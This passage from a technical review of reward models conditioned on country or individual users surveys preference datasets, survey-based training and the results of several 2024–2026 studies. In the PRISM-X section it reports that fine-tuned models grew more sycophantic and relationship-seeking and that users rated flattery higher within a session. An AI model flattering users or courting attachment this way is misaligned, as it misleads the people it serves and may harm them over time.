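
The finest label is an ID, for which the reward model learns a separate set of weights. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, designed a model to measure how much these weights add:

$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

Here $e$ is an existing reward model's vector representation of a prompt and answer, $V$ holds a few learned directions in that vector space, $\bar w$ is the shared weighting of those directions, and $\delta_u$ is user $u$'s departure from it. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero gives a pooled model, so the difference in accuracy between the full and pooled models shows how much the personal part contributes.

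On Community Alignment, a data set from five countries, the pooled part beat the original reward model by about 3 percentage points. The personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points and didn't help even for users with more than 250 preference pairs. For new users, it never beat the shared weighting, and with only five pairs to learn from, it made predictions 1.2 points worse.

To check that their method could detect differences, Eldagla and colleagues invented users with known, conflicting tastes. Among these users, a user's own weights beat a random other user's by 40 points. The method could still have missed weaker or less clear-cut differences. They also kept only English data from 200 users, which probably removed much of the cultural variation in the original dataset.

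This seems to contradict Orlikowski and colleagues, who found a rater's ID the most useful information. The kind of rating may partly explain the difference. Orlikowski's raters mostly placed single texts on a five-point scale, and some people rate everything as more offensive than others do. An ID captures that habit immediately, but preference pairs cancel it because only the difference between two scores counts. The sensitivity to toxicity that Sorensen and colleagues found may partly reflect the same habit. If so, data sets of single ratings make personal labels look more useful than they are for a reward model trained on pairs.

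### What 530 people preferred when they came back

Predicting people's old choices is a weaker test than asking the same people to use the resulting model. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned two years later and talked to four models without knowing which was which.

The base model was Llama 3.1 8B with no extra training. The researchers fine-tuned a pooled version on all participants' PRISM preferences. A personal version added ten learned input vectors for each participant, tied to their PRISM ID. A prompted version kept the original weights and added a description of the user to the prompt. For half of the participants, this description was based on demographics such as age, gender and employment status. For the other half, it also included a summary that GPT-4o had written from their earlier preferences and conversations. Some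 prompted versions used the larger 70B Llama.

Both fine-tuned versions used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry form, with the change in an answer's log-probability in place of the score.

Each participant did four rounds: one on any topic, one on their values, one on something controversial, and one on emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. In each round they wrote one prompt, chose among four models' first responses, continued talking to all four, and then ranked and rated them. They also said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10.

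| Model | First response chosen | Rating (0–100), against base | Weekly payment, against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Pooled fine-tuning achieved three quarters of the gain in ratings without using any information about the person. The remaining 1.46 points were statistically significant. The gap in first choices was of borderline significance, and after the full conversation the two models did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first. Fine-tuning also kept its advantage on emotional wellbeing.

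Prompts built from demographics had the lowest average rating, at 52. Prompts with the summary averaged 59, and personal fine-tuning averaged 65. Personal fine-tuning beat the base model by about 6 points, so the base model must have averaged around 59. The summaries therefore seem to have changed ratings little and the demographics to have lowered them.

Some of that harm came from the prompted models' shorter responses. First responses averaged 262 characters for the prompted models, 306 for the base model and 355 for the fine-tuned ones, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted models' disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant, and the pooled model's lead shrank considerably. The personal model still beat the base model on every measure, which is the best evidence in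 the study that the personal vectors encode more than a preference for long answers.

Fine-tuning also raised the models' scores for sycophancy (flattery and too-ready agreement) by 0.50 and for relationship-seeking (acting more like a friend than a tool) by 0.63, as graded by an AI on a scale from 1 to 10. With length held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. People reward these traits within a single session, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the long-term effects on users may be bad. Adding a country label to a reward model would not prevent this, because the model would still learn from the same kind of judgments.

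The study also tested whether a simulated participant could replace the real one. GPT-4o received each person's demographics and written statements about values and AI behaviour, then read their four conversations and ranked the models. It reproduced the overall order except for swapping the two fine-tuned models, but it picked the individual's favourite only 40.1% of the time, where chance is 25%. People's own ratings matched their rankings 68.8% of the time. As in Wang's experiment, a description of the person was enough to predict aggregate preferences but not individual ones.

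When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% of participants agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Participants also found it much more acceptable for a system to learn from what they tell it, through ratings or stated preferences, than from what it infers from demographics or chat history (74.2 versus 52.5 out of 100).

PRISM-X had no model conditioned on country, so it didn't directly measure how much a country label helps. With unlimited data, a personal label would help at least as much as a country label, so the small gain from personal labels would be an upper limit on the gain from country labels. But PRISM has only about 46 ratings per person. A model conditioned on country learns from the ratings of everyone in that country, so it could still learn differences too small to learn from one person's ratings. The sample also leans Western and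 English-speaking, and many participants may have returned to their old topics, on which the pooled model had already trained.

### A rule for choosing

The evidence favours starting with a pooled model trained on raters from many countries, and adding a label only if it passes two tests on people who contributed no training ratings. The label must lower the loss, as measured by $I(g)$, and change which answer scores higher on enough pairs for users to notice. If two labels do about equally well, the developer should use the one that users provide knowingly.

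For a model of norms, the first label to try is the country where the action takes place, which usually has to come from the prompt. For a model of preferences, the first label to try is the user's country, provided each country has enough raters to estimate its average. Language can stand in for country only where nearly all its speakers live in one country. Even then the developer needs local ratings, since five of six models' answers to Dutch prompts reflected American values more than Dutch ones.

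Age, gender, education and religion should stay out of the input until they are shown to improve predictions for raters outside the training data, because they can identify individual raters the model has already seen. An optional statement of values that users write and edit themselves is worth offering, especially for topics that divide people within a country. A learned user identity should be the last option, because it needs a long history from each user, and Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from it even for people with more than 250 preference pairs.

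## Collecting preference ratings that record the rater's background

A developer can test a country label only on ratings that record the rater's country, and the best-known public preference data don't. Anthropic's collection on helpfulness and harmlessness has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, all in English, with no record of who made which choice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) lists these figures beside those of newer collections that do identify the rater.

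### What the public data sets contain

PRISM covers the most countries. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each person filled in a survey about their background and how an AI should behave. The researchers asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something they valued, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four of 21 language models replied to each opening prompt. The rater scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. From the second turn on, they rated two replies from the model they had liked best. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated replies.

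Kirk and colleagues chose sliders partly because ratings can be turned into rankings, and so into preference pairs, but rankings cannot be turned back into ratings. They also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so that the ratings would not depend on length. A reward model trained on PRISM therefore learns little about long answers.

Community Alignment, built by Zhang and colleagues at Meta, covers fewer countries than PRISM but has many more people in each. Its 3,603 raters live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and they chose the best of four answers 233,319 times. They made two thirds of these choices in a language other than English, and gave a written reason for 44% of all choices. PRISM's raters scored each answer separately, so the comparable figure for PRISM is the number of answer sets they judged, which is 27,172.

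*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that OpenAI released in January 2026. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on disputed topics. They also rated statements about what a good answer would do, from −10 to 10, and could add their own statements. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. The full version of the dataset keeps conflicting statements like these. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible statements per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among their participants, so it is unsuitable for modelling cultural differences.

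DICES and D3CODE contain judgments of harm, not preferences between answers. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part, 173 raters in the United States and India each judged some of 990 conversations. In the other, 123 Americans each judged all 350 conversations. For *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), 4,309 people in 21 countries rated social media comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", then answered a 36-statement questionnaire about their moral values.

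| Data set | Raters per country | Countries | Languages | Do raters share prompts? | Background collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | At least 300 in the US and UK, about 27 elsewhere | 75 by birth | English | No, each person writes their own | Age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence |
| Community Alignment | About 720 | 5 | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Partly: 2,582 prompts have ten or more raters | Country, age, gender, ethnicity |
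| CoVal | About 330 in the US, 37 elsewhere | 19 | English prompts | Yes, about 17 raters per prompt | Country, age, gender, race, education, AI use |
| DICES (990) | About 87 | 2 | English | Yes, 60 to 70 raters per conversation | Country, age group, gender, ethnicity |
| DICES (350) | 123 | 1 | English | Yes, everyone rates everything | Age group, gender, ethnicity |
| D3CODE | About 205 | 21 | English | Yes, at least 24 raters per comment | Country, age, gender, social status, moral values |

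Most of the per-country figures are the total divided by the number of countries. PRISM's 27 is the average across 33 national studies, excluding the British and American samples.

D3CODE also gives a rough check on the survey finding that differences between countries account for a small share of variation. Raters from the same region agreed with one another only a little more than with raters from elsewhere. In Sub-Saharan Africa, the most distinct region, reliability was 0.14 among the region's raters and 0.10 between them and raters from other regions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Davani and colleagues had picked half of the comments because earlier raters disagreed about them, which lowers both numbers.

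### Who chooses the prompt

Letting raters write their own prompts produces realistic requests, but it confounds country with topic. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether a person's identity predicted which topics they raised. After controlling for conversation type, they found that 11% of the effects were significant at a level where chance alone would produce 1%. People born in the United States asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

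If Americans wrote nearly all the prompts about abortion, a reward model conditioned on country would have almost no Kenyan ratings for that topic. To predict a Kenyan user's preferences about abortion, it would have to extrapolate from Kenyan ratings on other subjects or fall back on what Americans preferred. Comparisons between groups can also mislead when the groups ask about different topics. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men who ask more often about aliens and a model that has little information about aliens. Men would seem to dislike the model, although women asking the same questions might dislike it just as much.

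In PRISM, the mix of rater backgrounds among similar prompts is moderate. Kirk and colleagues found that, in 84% of clusters of very similar prompts, the raters who wrote them were at least as demographically varied as random sampling would produce. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious raters asked whether God exists. But each rater saw different answers, so we can't observe them disagreeing about the same pair.

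PRISM therefore can't show how many preference pairs have opposite majorities in different countries. Community Alignment can, on its 2,582 shared prompts.

Shared prompts also have a drawback, because somebody has to choose them. CoVal's prompts test passages of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. One asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, so a participant in Chile judges an answer about another country's affairs. Zhang and colleagues had raters begin some conversations from a fixed prompt and others from their own, and write every later message themselves. This seems the best available design for a cultural reward model, because the fixed prompts show where countries disagree and the raters' own prompts show what people in each country ask.

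### Who is in the panel, and in which language

The Brazilian raters in a preference data set are usually people who have signed up to a paid research site and read English well. Prolific's members outside Britain and America are mostly in Europe and North America. Kirk and colleagues opened separate studies in 33 countries to balance their sample across regions, but matched only the British and American samples to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. They describe the sample as still skewed towards white, Western and educated people. CoVal's participants also had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, according to OpenAI's account of their recruitment, *Collective alignment* (2025).

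If English-speaking Brazilians resemble Americans more than other Brazilians do, which is plausible, a panel that includes only English speakers will understate how much Brazil and the United States differ. Weighting the ratings can correct for too many young people or men, but not for the absence of Brazilians who don't speak English, because there are no ratings from them to weight.

The 233,319 choices in Community Alignment came from raters on a data-labelling platform, and a subset of 2,215 raters is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues also ran a nationally representative survey of 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, but that was a separate study.

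Working in English also removes some of the choices that raters would have in their own language. German speakers choose between *du* and *Sie* for "you", and Japanese speakers show respect through verb forms, but ratings of English answers can't record which form a rater would want. Davani and colleagues add that English comments probably contain fewer insults aimed at groups in particular regions. They did not ask about caste because it has no equivalent in most of the countries they studied.

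Raters could mark a comment as one they did not understand. Those in Western Europe, North America and Oceania did so for about 6% of comments, compared with about 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and in the region covering China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. One would expect the reverse, but perhaps people who had to claim fluent English to qualify were reluctant to admit confusion and guessed instead. If so, the data includes their guesses as their region's view of what is offensive.

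Zhang and colleagues had professionals translate every prompt and answer in their survey into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. This lets people read the same content in their own language, although a translated answer may still follow English conventions.

### Answers too alike to disagree about

Ratings only capture preferences among the replies that raters are shown. If a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, some raters would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one. When all four replies are secular, a religious rater picks the best-written one, and the data don't show that raters wanted different replies.

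Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens. They wrote 60 everyday prompts and, for each one, prepared answers that leaned towards opposite values, plus a balanced answer. Most sets of answers varied along two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey: from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy). Each of the 15,000 people in the YouGov survey chose among the answers to 20 prompts, and in all five countries their choices spread widely over both dimensions.

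The researchers then put the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge which way each answer leaned. On answers whose leaning was already known, GPT-4o was right 80 to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in a secular, self-expressive region that contained only 41% of the people. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

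The 41% figure is rough. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, a person's position on each rests on about seven choices, and someone choosing at random would land more than 0.15 from the middle of the 0-to-1 scale about a third of the time. Some of the spread among people is therefore chance. The evidence about the answers is firmer. When a model generated four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%.

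Their remedy, negatively correlated sampling, makes the answers depend on one another. They ask the model once for four responses "that represent diverse values" instead of asking it four times. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentions neither.

To find out whether this matters for training, they took PRISM's prompts and made three versions of the data:

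- four independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B,
- PRISM's original answers from 21 models,
- four answers that Llama wrote together under the new instruction.

GPT-4o played a rater who always prefers one pole of one dimension, and the researchers trained models on its choices by several methods, including DPO and GRPO. With either of the first two versions, the trained models expressed the chosen value better than the original model only about as often as chance would predict. With the third, they did so about 70 to 90% of the time. Using 21 different models to write the answers had not helped, because all 21 lean toward the same values.

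The same judge chose the preferred answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows that a consistent preference can be learned from such data, but not that the models learned what any group of people wants. It is still strong evidence about PRISM, because if the answers don't reveal a preference, recruiting raters from more countries won't reveal it either. Country-specific reward models trained on PRISM, such as those of Oh and colleagues, have the same limit.

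Varied answers don't guarantee that conditioning will help much. Community Alignment used the new sampling for three of the four opening answers, yet Eldagla and colleagues found almost no benefit from personal weights on the English part of the dataset. A reward model trained on sharply contrasting answers may also be poor at ranking the 16 similar ones that a policy writes for best-of-N, so a developer should test it on the policy's own answers too.

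### From ratings to training data

After collecting ratings, the developer has to decide whose ratings to use, how fine a scale to keep and how to handle disagreement. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied all three in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale. An unfiltered model wrote the answers, so that some would be objectionable. Each of the 1,761 prompt–answer pairs had about three raters, who disagreed in 85% of cases.

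Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they most likely describe the odds of a higher rating rather than its size. The regression also included the rater's country, but the paper lists no effect for it. Comparing two rich Western countries is a weak test, but the result fits the general pattern of larger differences within countries than between them.

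Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven small models with DPO on different versions of the ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers. The table gives the change in toxicity compared with the same models before fine-tuning.

| Version of the toxicity ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Five-point scale, ratings averaged | −0.229 |
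| Three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | −0.198 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's judgment per answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by a further 0.035. Using the full set of ratings instead of a majority vote made more than twice that difference. So a developer could spend heavily on a balanced panel and then lose more than it gained if it combines the ratings by majority vote.

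Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information that majority voting throws away. Differences in the amount of data could explain part of the result more simply. Keeping only unanimous answers discards about 85% of them, and the two-point version loses every neutral rating. Averaging reduces the ratings to one number per answer and doesn't record who dissented, yet it did about as well as keeping everything. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for keeping degrees of opinion than for keeping minority opinions.

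GPT-4o-mini scored models trained on white participants' ratings 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings. The researchers had found 85% agreement between its judgments and those of human experts. But no Black readers judged whether the model trained on their group's ratings suited them better, as a culture-conditioned reward model is meant to do.

Developers of a culture-conditioned reward model are safest storing every rating on its original scale with the rater's ID. They can compute an average or a majority later, but can't recover the individual ratings from either.

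### How many raters a country needs

Suppose 30 raters in a country each make 20 comparisons, which is close to what PRISM offers for most of its countries. A reward model predicts 60% of the 600 choices correctly. How far could that 60% be from the model's true accuracy in the country?

With 600 independent comparisons, the 95% interval would be about 4 points either side. But one person's choices resemble each other. A model that has learned to favour short answers will be right again and again about a rater who likes them and wrong again and again about one who doesn't. Write $q$ for the correlation between the model's successes on two comparisons by the same rater, and $m$ for the number of comparisons per rater. The variance of the measured accuracy then grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

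$$1 + (m-1)\,q = 1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$$

The value 0.1 is an assumption, and a pilot study can estimate it. Dividing 600 by 2.9 gives an effective sample of about 207 comparisons, and the interval becomes

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{207}} \approx 0.067$$

or about 7 points either side. The true accuracy could be anywhere from 53% to 67%. An ideal country label with a between-country share of 0.1 lifts accuracy from 50% to 60% at best, so this test could hardly tell a nearly perfect conditioned model from one that barely beats a coin.

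Collecting more comparisons from the same people helps little. As $m$ grows, the effective sample approaches but never exceeds $30/0.1 = 300$, so the interval stays above 5 points. Spreading the same 600 comparisons over 60 raters gives an effective sample slightly above that limit.

Testing the global and conditioned models on the same comparisons also helps, because only comparisons where the two models pick different answers count towards the gap. If they differ on a fifth of the comparisons, the interval for the accuracy gap in one country is about 6 points either side. Pooling 20 countries with samples of this size narrows it to about 1.4 points. The developer could then show that labels help on average, but not in which countries.

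To measure accuracy in each country to within 3 percentage points, with 20 comparisons per person, the developer needs about 150 raters per country. For 20 countries that is 3,000 people, twice the size of PRISM. At PRISM's pay of £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, wages would total about £31,500, which is little for an AI company. Recruiting the raters is harder. Kirk and colleagues opened a national study in every country where Prolific had more than one eligible worker, and covered 33 countries.

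## Using opinion surveys as training data

Opinion surveys already reach people whom developers of reward models struggle to recruit. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey interviewed about 1,500 people per country on average, while PRISM has about 27 raters in most of its countries. National surveys also include people who speak no English and have never joined a paid research site, and they publish the share of people in each country who chose each answer. However, surveys record what people think about an issue, not which of two written answers they would rather read.

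### What the data sets hold

The World Values Survey covers views on family, work, religion, politics and morality. Papers that use its latest wave report between 57 and about 66 countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) combined 353 of the survey's questions with 2,203 from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The resulting dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, including whether men make better business executives than women and whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

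According to Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023), each row holds a question, its answer options and the percentage of people in each country who chose each option. The dataset does not include individual respondents, so developers can condition only on country. Each example in WorldValuesBench, released in 2024, pairs an individual World Values Survey respondent's demographic attributes and a question with that person's answer.

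Durmus and colleagues built their data set to measure models, but one of their results is a good argument for training on it. They asked an Anthropic model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. The model put 73.9% of its probability on "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of Russian respondents had chosen. Training on the actual survey shares would correct this exaggeration.

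### From answer shares to reward gaps

The Bradley-Terry model covers a choice between two answers. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the rule to any number of options, so that the probability of choosing option $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}}$$

If we treat a country's answer shares as these probabilities, the sum cancels when we divide one share by another, and the reward gap between two options is

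$$r_i - r_j = \ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

Pew Research Center's *Topline Results* (2015) lists how many people in five Latin American countries approved of the United States re-establishing diplomatic relations with Cuba. In Argentina 78% approved and 8% disapproved, so the gap is $\ln(0.78/0.08) = 2.28$. In Mexico 54% approved and 24% disapproved, so the gap is $\ln(0.54/0.24) = 0.81$.

To train on these numbers, a developer writes one text that expresses approval and one that expresses disapproval. Each country then contributes a preference pair with a fractional label, $q = p_i/(p_i + p_j)$, which is 0.91 for Argentina and 0.69 for Mexico. The loss becomes

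$$\mathcal{L} = -q \ln \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\ln\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the model's score gap under that country's label. It is lowest when $\Delta$ equals the gap computed from the shares.

The large samples make these targets precise. Pew Research Center (2015) interviewed 6,000 people in six countries, about 1,000 in each. If these were simple random samples, the 95% interval would be about ±0.23 for Argentina's gap and ±0.15 for Mexico's. A panel of 27 people with the same distribution of opinions as Argentina would give an interval of roughly ±1.4. National samples are somewhat less precise than simple random ones because interviewers visit clusters of households.

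However, a majority approved in all five countries, so a global reward model would rank the two texts correctly everywhere and adding the country label would not improve best-of-N. The label is more useful for another question in the same survey, which asked people for their opinion of Cuba itself. In Chile, 49% were favourable and 40% unfavourable, while in Mexico 19% were favourable and 56% unfavourable. The gaps are +0.20 and −1.08, so the order of the two texts reverses between the countries.

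### "Don't know"

In Mexico, 22% of people gave no opinion on diplomatic relations, compared with 14% in Argentina. Pew's figures combine those who did not know with those who refused to answer.

GlobalOpinionQA keeps "don't know" as an answer option. If a developer also keeps it, the conversion above scores "don't know" $\ln(0.14/0.08) = 0.56$ higher than "disapprove" in Argentina. A reward model trained on these scores would rank a noncommittal reply above a critical one. But people who tell an interviewer that they don't know aren't asking a chatbot to be vague, and they may want more information than anyone else in the sample.

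Dropping undecided respondents leaves the gap between approval and disapproval unchanged, because the gap depends only on the ratio of the two shares. The developer then assumes that the undecided would have split as the decided did. The table shows how far the gap could move if all of them approved or all of them disapproved.

| Country | Approve | Disapprove | Don't know or refused | Gap | Gap if all the undecided disapproved | Gap if all approved |
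|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 78% | 8% | 14% | 2.28 | 1.27 | 2.44 |
| Brazil | 67% | 16% | 17% | 1.43 | 0.71 | 1.66 |
| Chile | 79% | 8% | 13% | 2.29 | 1.32 | 2.44 |
| Mexico | 54% | 24% | 22% | 0.81 | 0.16 | 1.15 |
| Venezuela | 77% | 14% | 8% | 1.70 | 1.25 | 1.80 |

Approval stays ahead in every case, and even Argentina's lowest possible gap is larger than Mexico's highest. But undecided respondents still add several times more uncertainty than sampling error does. It seems best to leave them out when calculating the gap, store their share separately, and give less weight in training to questions that many people couldn't answer.

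### First choices and pairwise choices

The formula can give badly wrong results for the many survey questions that use a graded scale. On the question about Cuba itself, 6% of Argentines were very favourable, 32% somewhat favourable, 26% somewhat unfavourable and 11% very unfavourable. The formula gives a gap of $\ln(0.06/0.26) = -1.47$ between "very favourable" and "somewhat unfavourable", which implies that 81% of Argentines would choose the unfavourable option if offered only these two.

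That can't be right, because 38% were favourable and 37% unfavourable. Most people who picked "somewhat favourable" would presumably choose "very favourable" over an unfavourable answer, so the split would be close to even. First-choice shares imply pairwise preferences only if, when an option is removed, its supporters move to the remaining options in proportion to those options' existing shares. On a graded scale, they mostly move to the neighbouring option. A developer can avoid the problem by merging the scale into two sides before computing the gap, but this loses information about how strongly people feel.

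### Training on the whole distribution: SubPOP

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained on all the answer shares at once. Their data set, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answer distribution, all from American surveys. The prompt contains the question and a description of a group, such as people living in the South. The model's output is a probability for each answer letter. For a question $q$ and group $g$, LoRA fine-tuning minimizes

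$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_H \,\|\, p_\theta\big) = \sum_{i} p_H(i \mid q, g)\,\ln\frac{p_H(i \mid q, g)}{p_\theta(i \mid q, g)}$$

where $p_H$ is the human share of option $i$ and $p_\theta$ the model's probability. This Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions match. It grows quickly when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose. If a model used Argentina's shares to predict Mexico's answers on diplomatic relations, the loss would be 0.16. If it put 98% on "approve" and 1% on each of the others, the loss would be 1.12, although both predictions have the correct majority.

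A language model computes $p_\theta$ by applying the formula from Luce's rule to its raw scores (logits) for the answer letters. The difference between two logits is therefore a difference in reward, so a model trained this way is already a conditioned reward model for survey options.

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. They tested the models on questions about topics outside the training data and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. They measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale. On the new topics, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an error of 0.173 when given only a prompt describing the group, hardly better than the 0.178 from giving every option equal probability. Fine-tuning reduced this to 0.106. Two random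 samples of the same human group differ by about 0.031.

Suh and colleagues say that fine-tuning reduced the distance on these questions by 32 to 46% compared with the best alternatives, but the average errors they report for their four models imply 32 to 40%. On the General Social Survey the reduction was 39 to 42%, which is good evidence that the models learned more than one pollster's style of question.

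The test on unseen groups is more relevant to culture. Fine-tuning closed 46.7% of the gap between the prompted model and the human floor for the 22 groups in the training data, and 44.7% for age groups, none of which were in the training data. A model could do this by getting better at predicting Americans in general, so Suh and colleagues also put the wrong group in the prompt. Among real people, groups with similar education give similar answers. The fine-tuned model's errors matched this pattern. They grew as the education level in the prompt moved further from the true one, even though the model was trained on only two of the six levels. The original model's errors showed no such pattern.

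Swapping the country labels would be a suitable check for any culture-conditioned reward model. If a model predicts Chilean preferences as accurately with the label "Japan" as with the label "Chile", the survey training has improved it without teaching it anything about Chile.

More data would help, but the gains shrink as the dataset grows. Training on a quarter of SubPOP gave 72 to 78% of the total improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that one of their models would need 25 times as much data to reduce its error from 0.096 to 0.07. All of these results come from one country and from multiple-choice questions.

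### Turning majorities into norms: CultureLLM and CultureRL

Earlier work used surveys to generate text. CultureLLM (2024) expanded a set of World Values Survey questions by automatic paraphrasing, then fine-tuned language models on the resulting questions and answers. *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the source of this description, keeps CultureLLM's generated questions but replaces its answers with a reward.

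Zhao and colleagues selected World Values Survey questions on which the most common answer differed between countries. They then used GPT-4o to pick out the 62 questions tied to cultural themes such as gender roles. For each country, they combined each question's topic with that country's most common answer to write a norm. Turkey's norms include the statement that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time. The researchers also sorted the questions into eight clusters by topic.

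During training, the policy answers a question, and the system looks up the country's norms in the nearest cluster. GPT-4o-mini acts as a generative reward model and compares the answer with those norms:

- it gives +1 if the answer supports at least one norm,
- it gives −1 if the answer contradicts any of them, whatever else it supports,
- it gives 0 if the answer is unrelated or evasive.

GRPO then adjusts the policy, a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. The reward is for fitting norms, although those norms come from what people told interviewers about themselves.

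The method ignores the size of the majority, so a view held by 51% of a country produces the same reward as one held by 95%. An answer that also presents the minority's view may receive a −1. The reward is also noisy. When the researchers labelled 101 answers by hand, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched theirs on 81%. All 101 answers concerned Chinese norms, so the model's accuracy for Iraq or Bangladesh is unknown.

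The test covered nine countries, and the main measure was how closely the model's answer distribution matched each country's on the World Values Survey, with 100 meaning identical. The original model averaged 72.5 across the nine countries, a single model fine-tuned on CultureLLM-style questions and answers averaged 79.5, and a single CultureRL model averaged 82.8. Since the reward came from the same survey, CultureRL's higher score mostly shows that its training worked as intended.

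The fine-tuned model barely improved on the original at content moderation in nine languages, a task less similar to the training data. It scored 42.1 against 41.2 on a measure that balances missed cases and false alarms, while CultureRL scored 48.2. More than 40% of CultureRL's gain came from Chinese.

### Surveys without training: a panel of personas

A third use of surveys needs no training. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes DISCA, a method that uses World Values Survey data to write four persona prompts for each country. Three represent a young, a middle-aged and an older adult, and the fourth represents the country as a whole. A model with fixed weights answers the same two-option question under each persona and once with no persona.

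For persona $i$, the method reads the gap $\delta_i$ between the model's logits for the two options, averaged over both orders of presentation so that a habit of choosing "A" cancels out. The average $\bar\delta$ over the personas says which way to move from the gap without a persona, $\delta_{\text{base}}$. How far to move should depend on how much the personas disagree. If each $\delta_i$ is the country's true gap plus independent noise with variance $\tau^2$, then the fraction of the step that minimizes the expected squared error is

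$$\gamma^* = \frac{\Delta_h^2}{\Delta_h^2 + \tau^2/N}$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the true distance from $\delta_{\text{base}}$ and $N$ the number of personas. With a true distance of 0.5 and four personas, the best fraction is 80% when $\tau = 0.5$ and 50% when $\tau = 1$.

No one knows $\Delta_h$ in practice, so DISCA approximates the rule. It searches around the average for small adjustments that no persona strongly opposes, runs the search twice, and shrinks the adjustment when the two runs disagree. It also pulls each decision towards a running average of its earlier decisions for the same country.

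Dao-Sy and colleagues tested seven models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human judgments about whom a self-driving car should spare. For 20 countries, they measured the distance between each model's preferences and the population's, such as the tendency to spare the young or the larger group. The DISCA method reduced this distance by 10 to 24% for six models and by 3% for the smallest. For Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, a prompt summarizing the country's values reduced the distance only from 0.454 to 0.452, while DISCA reduced it to 0.346.

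Disagreement between personas mattered very little. Removing the search for adjustments made the results slightly better on all seven models, and plain averaging of the personas with the same running average did slightly better than DISCA. Most of the gain came from the panel and the running average. Country information mattered only modestly. Using a random country's profile or the most distant one raised the error by 0.001 to 0.003 for one model, from about 0.36, and by about 0.02 for a larger one.

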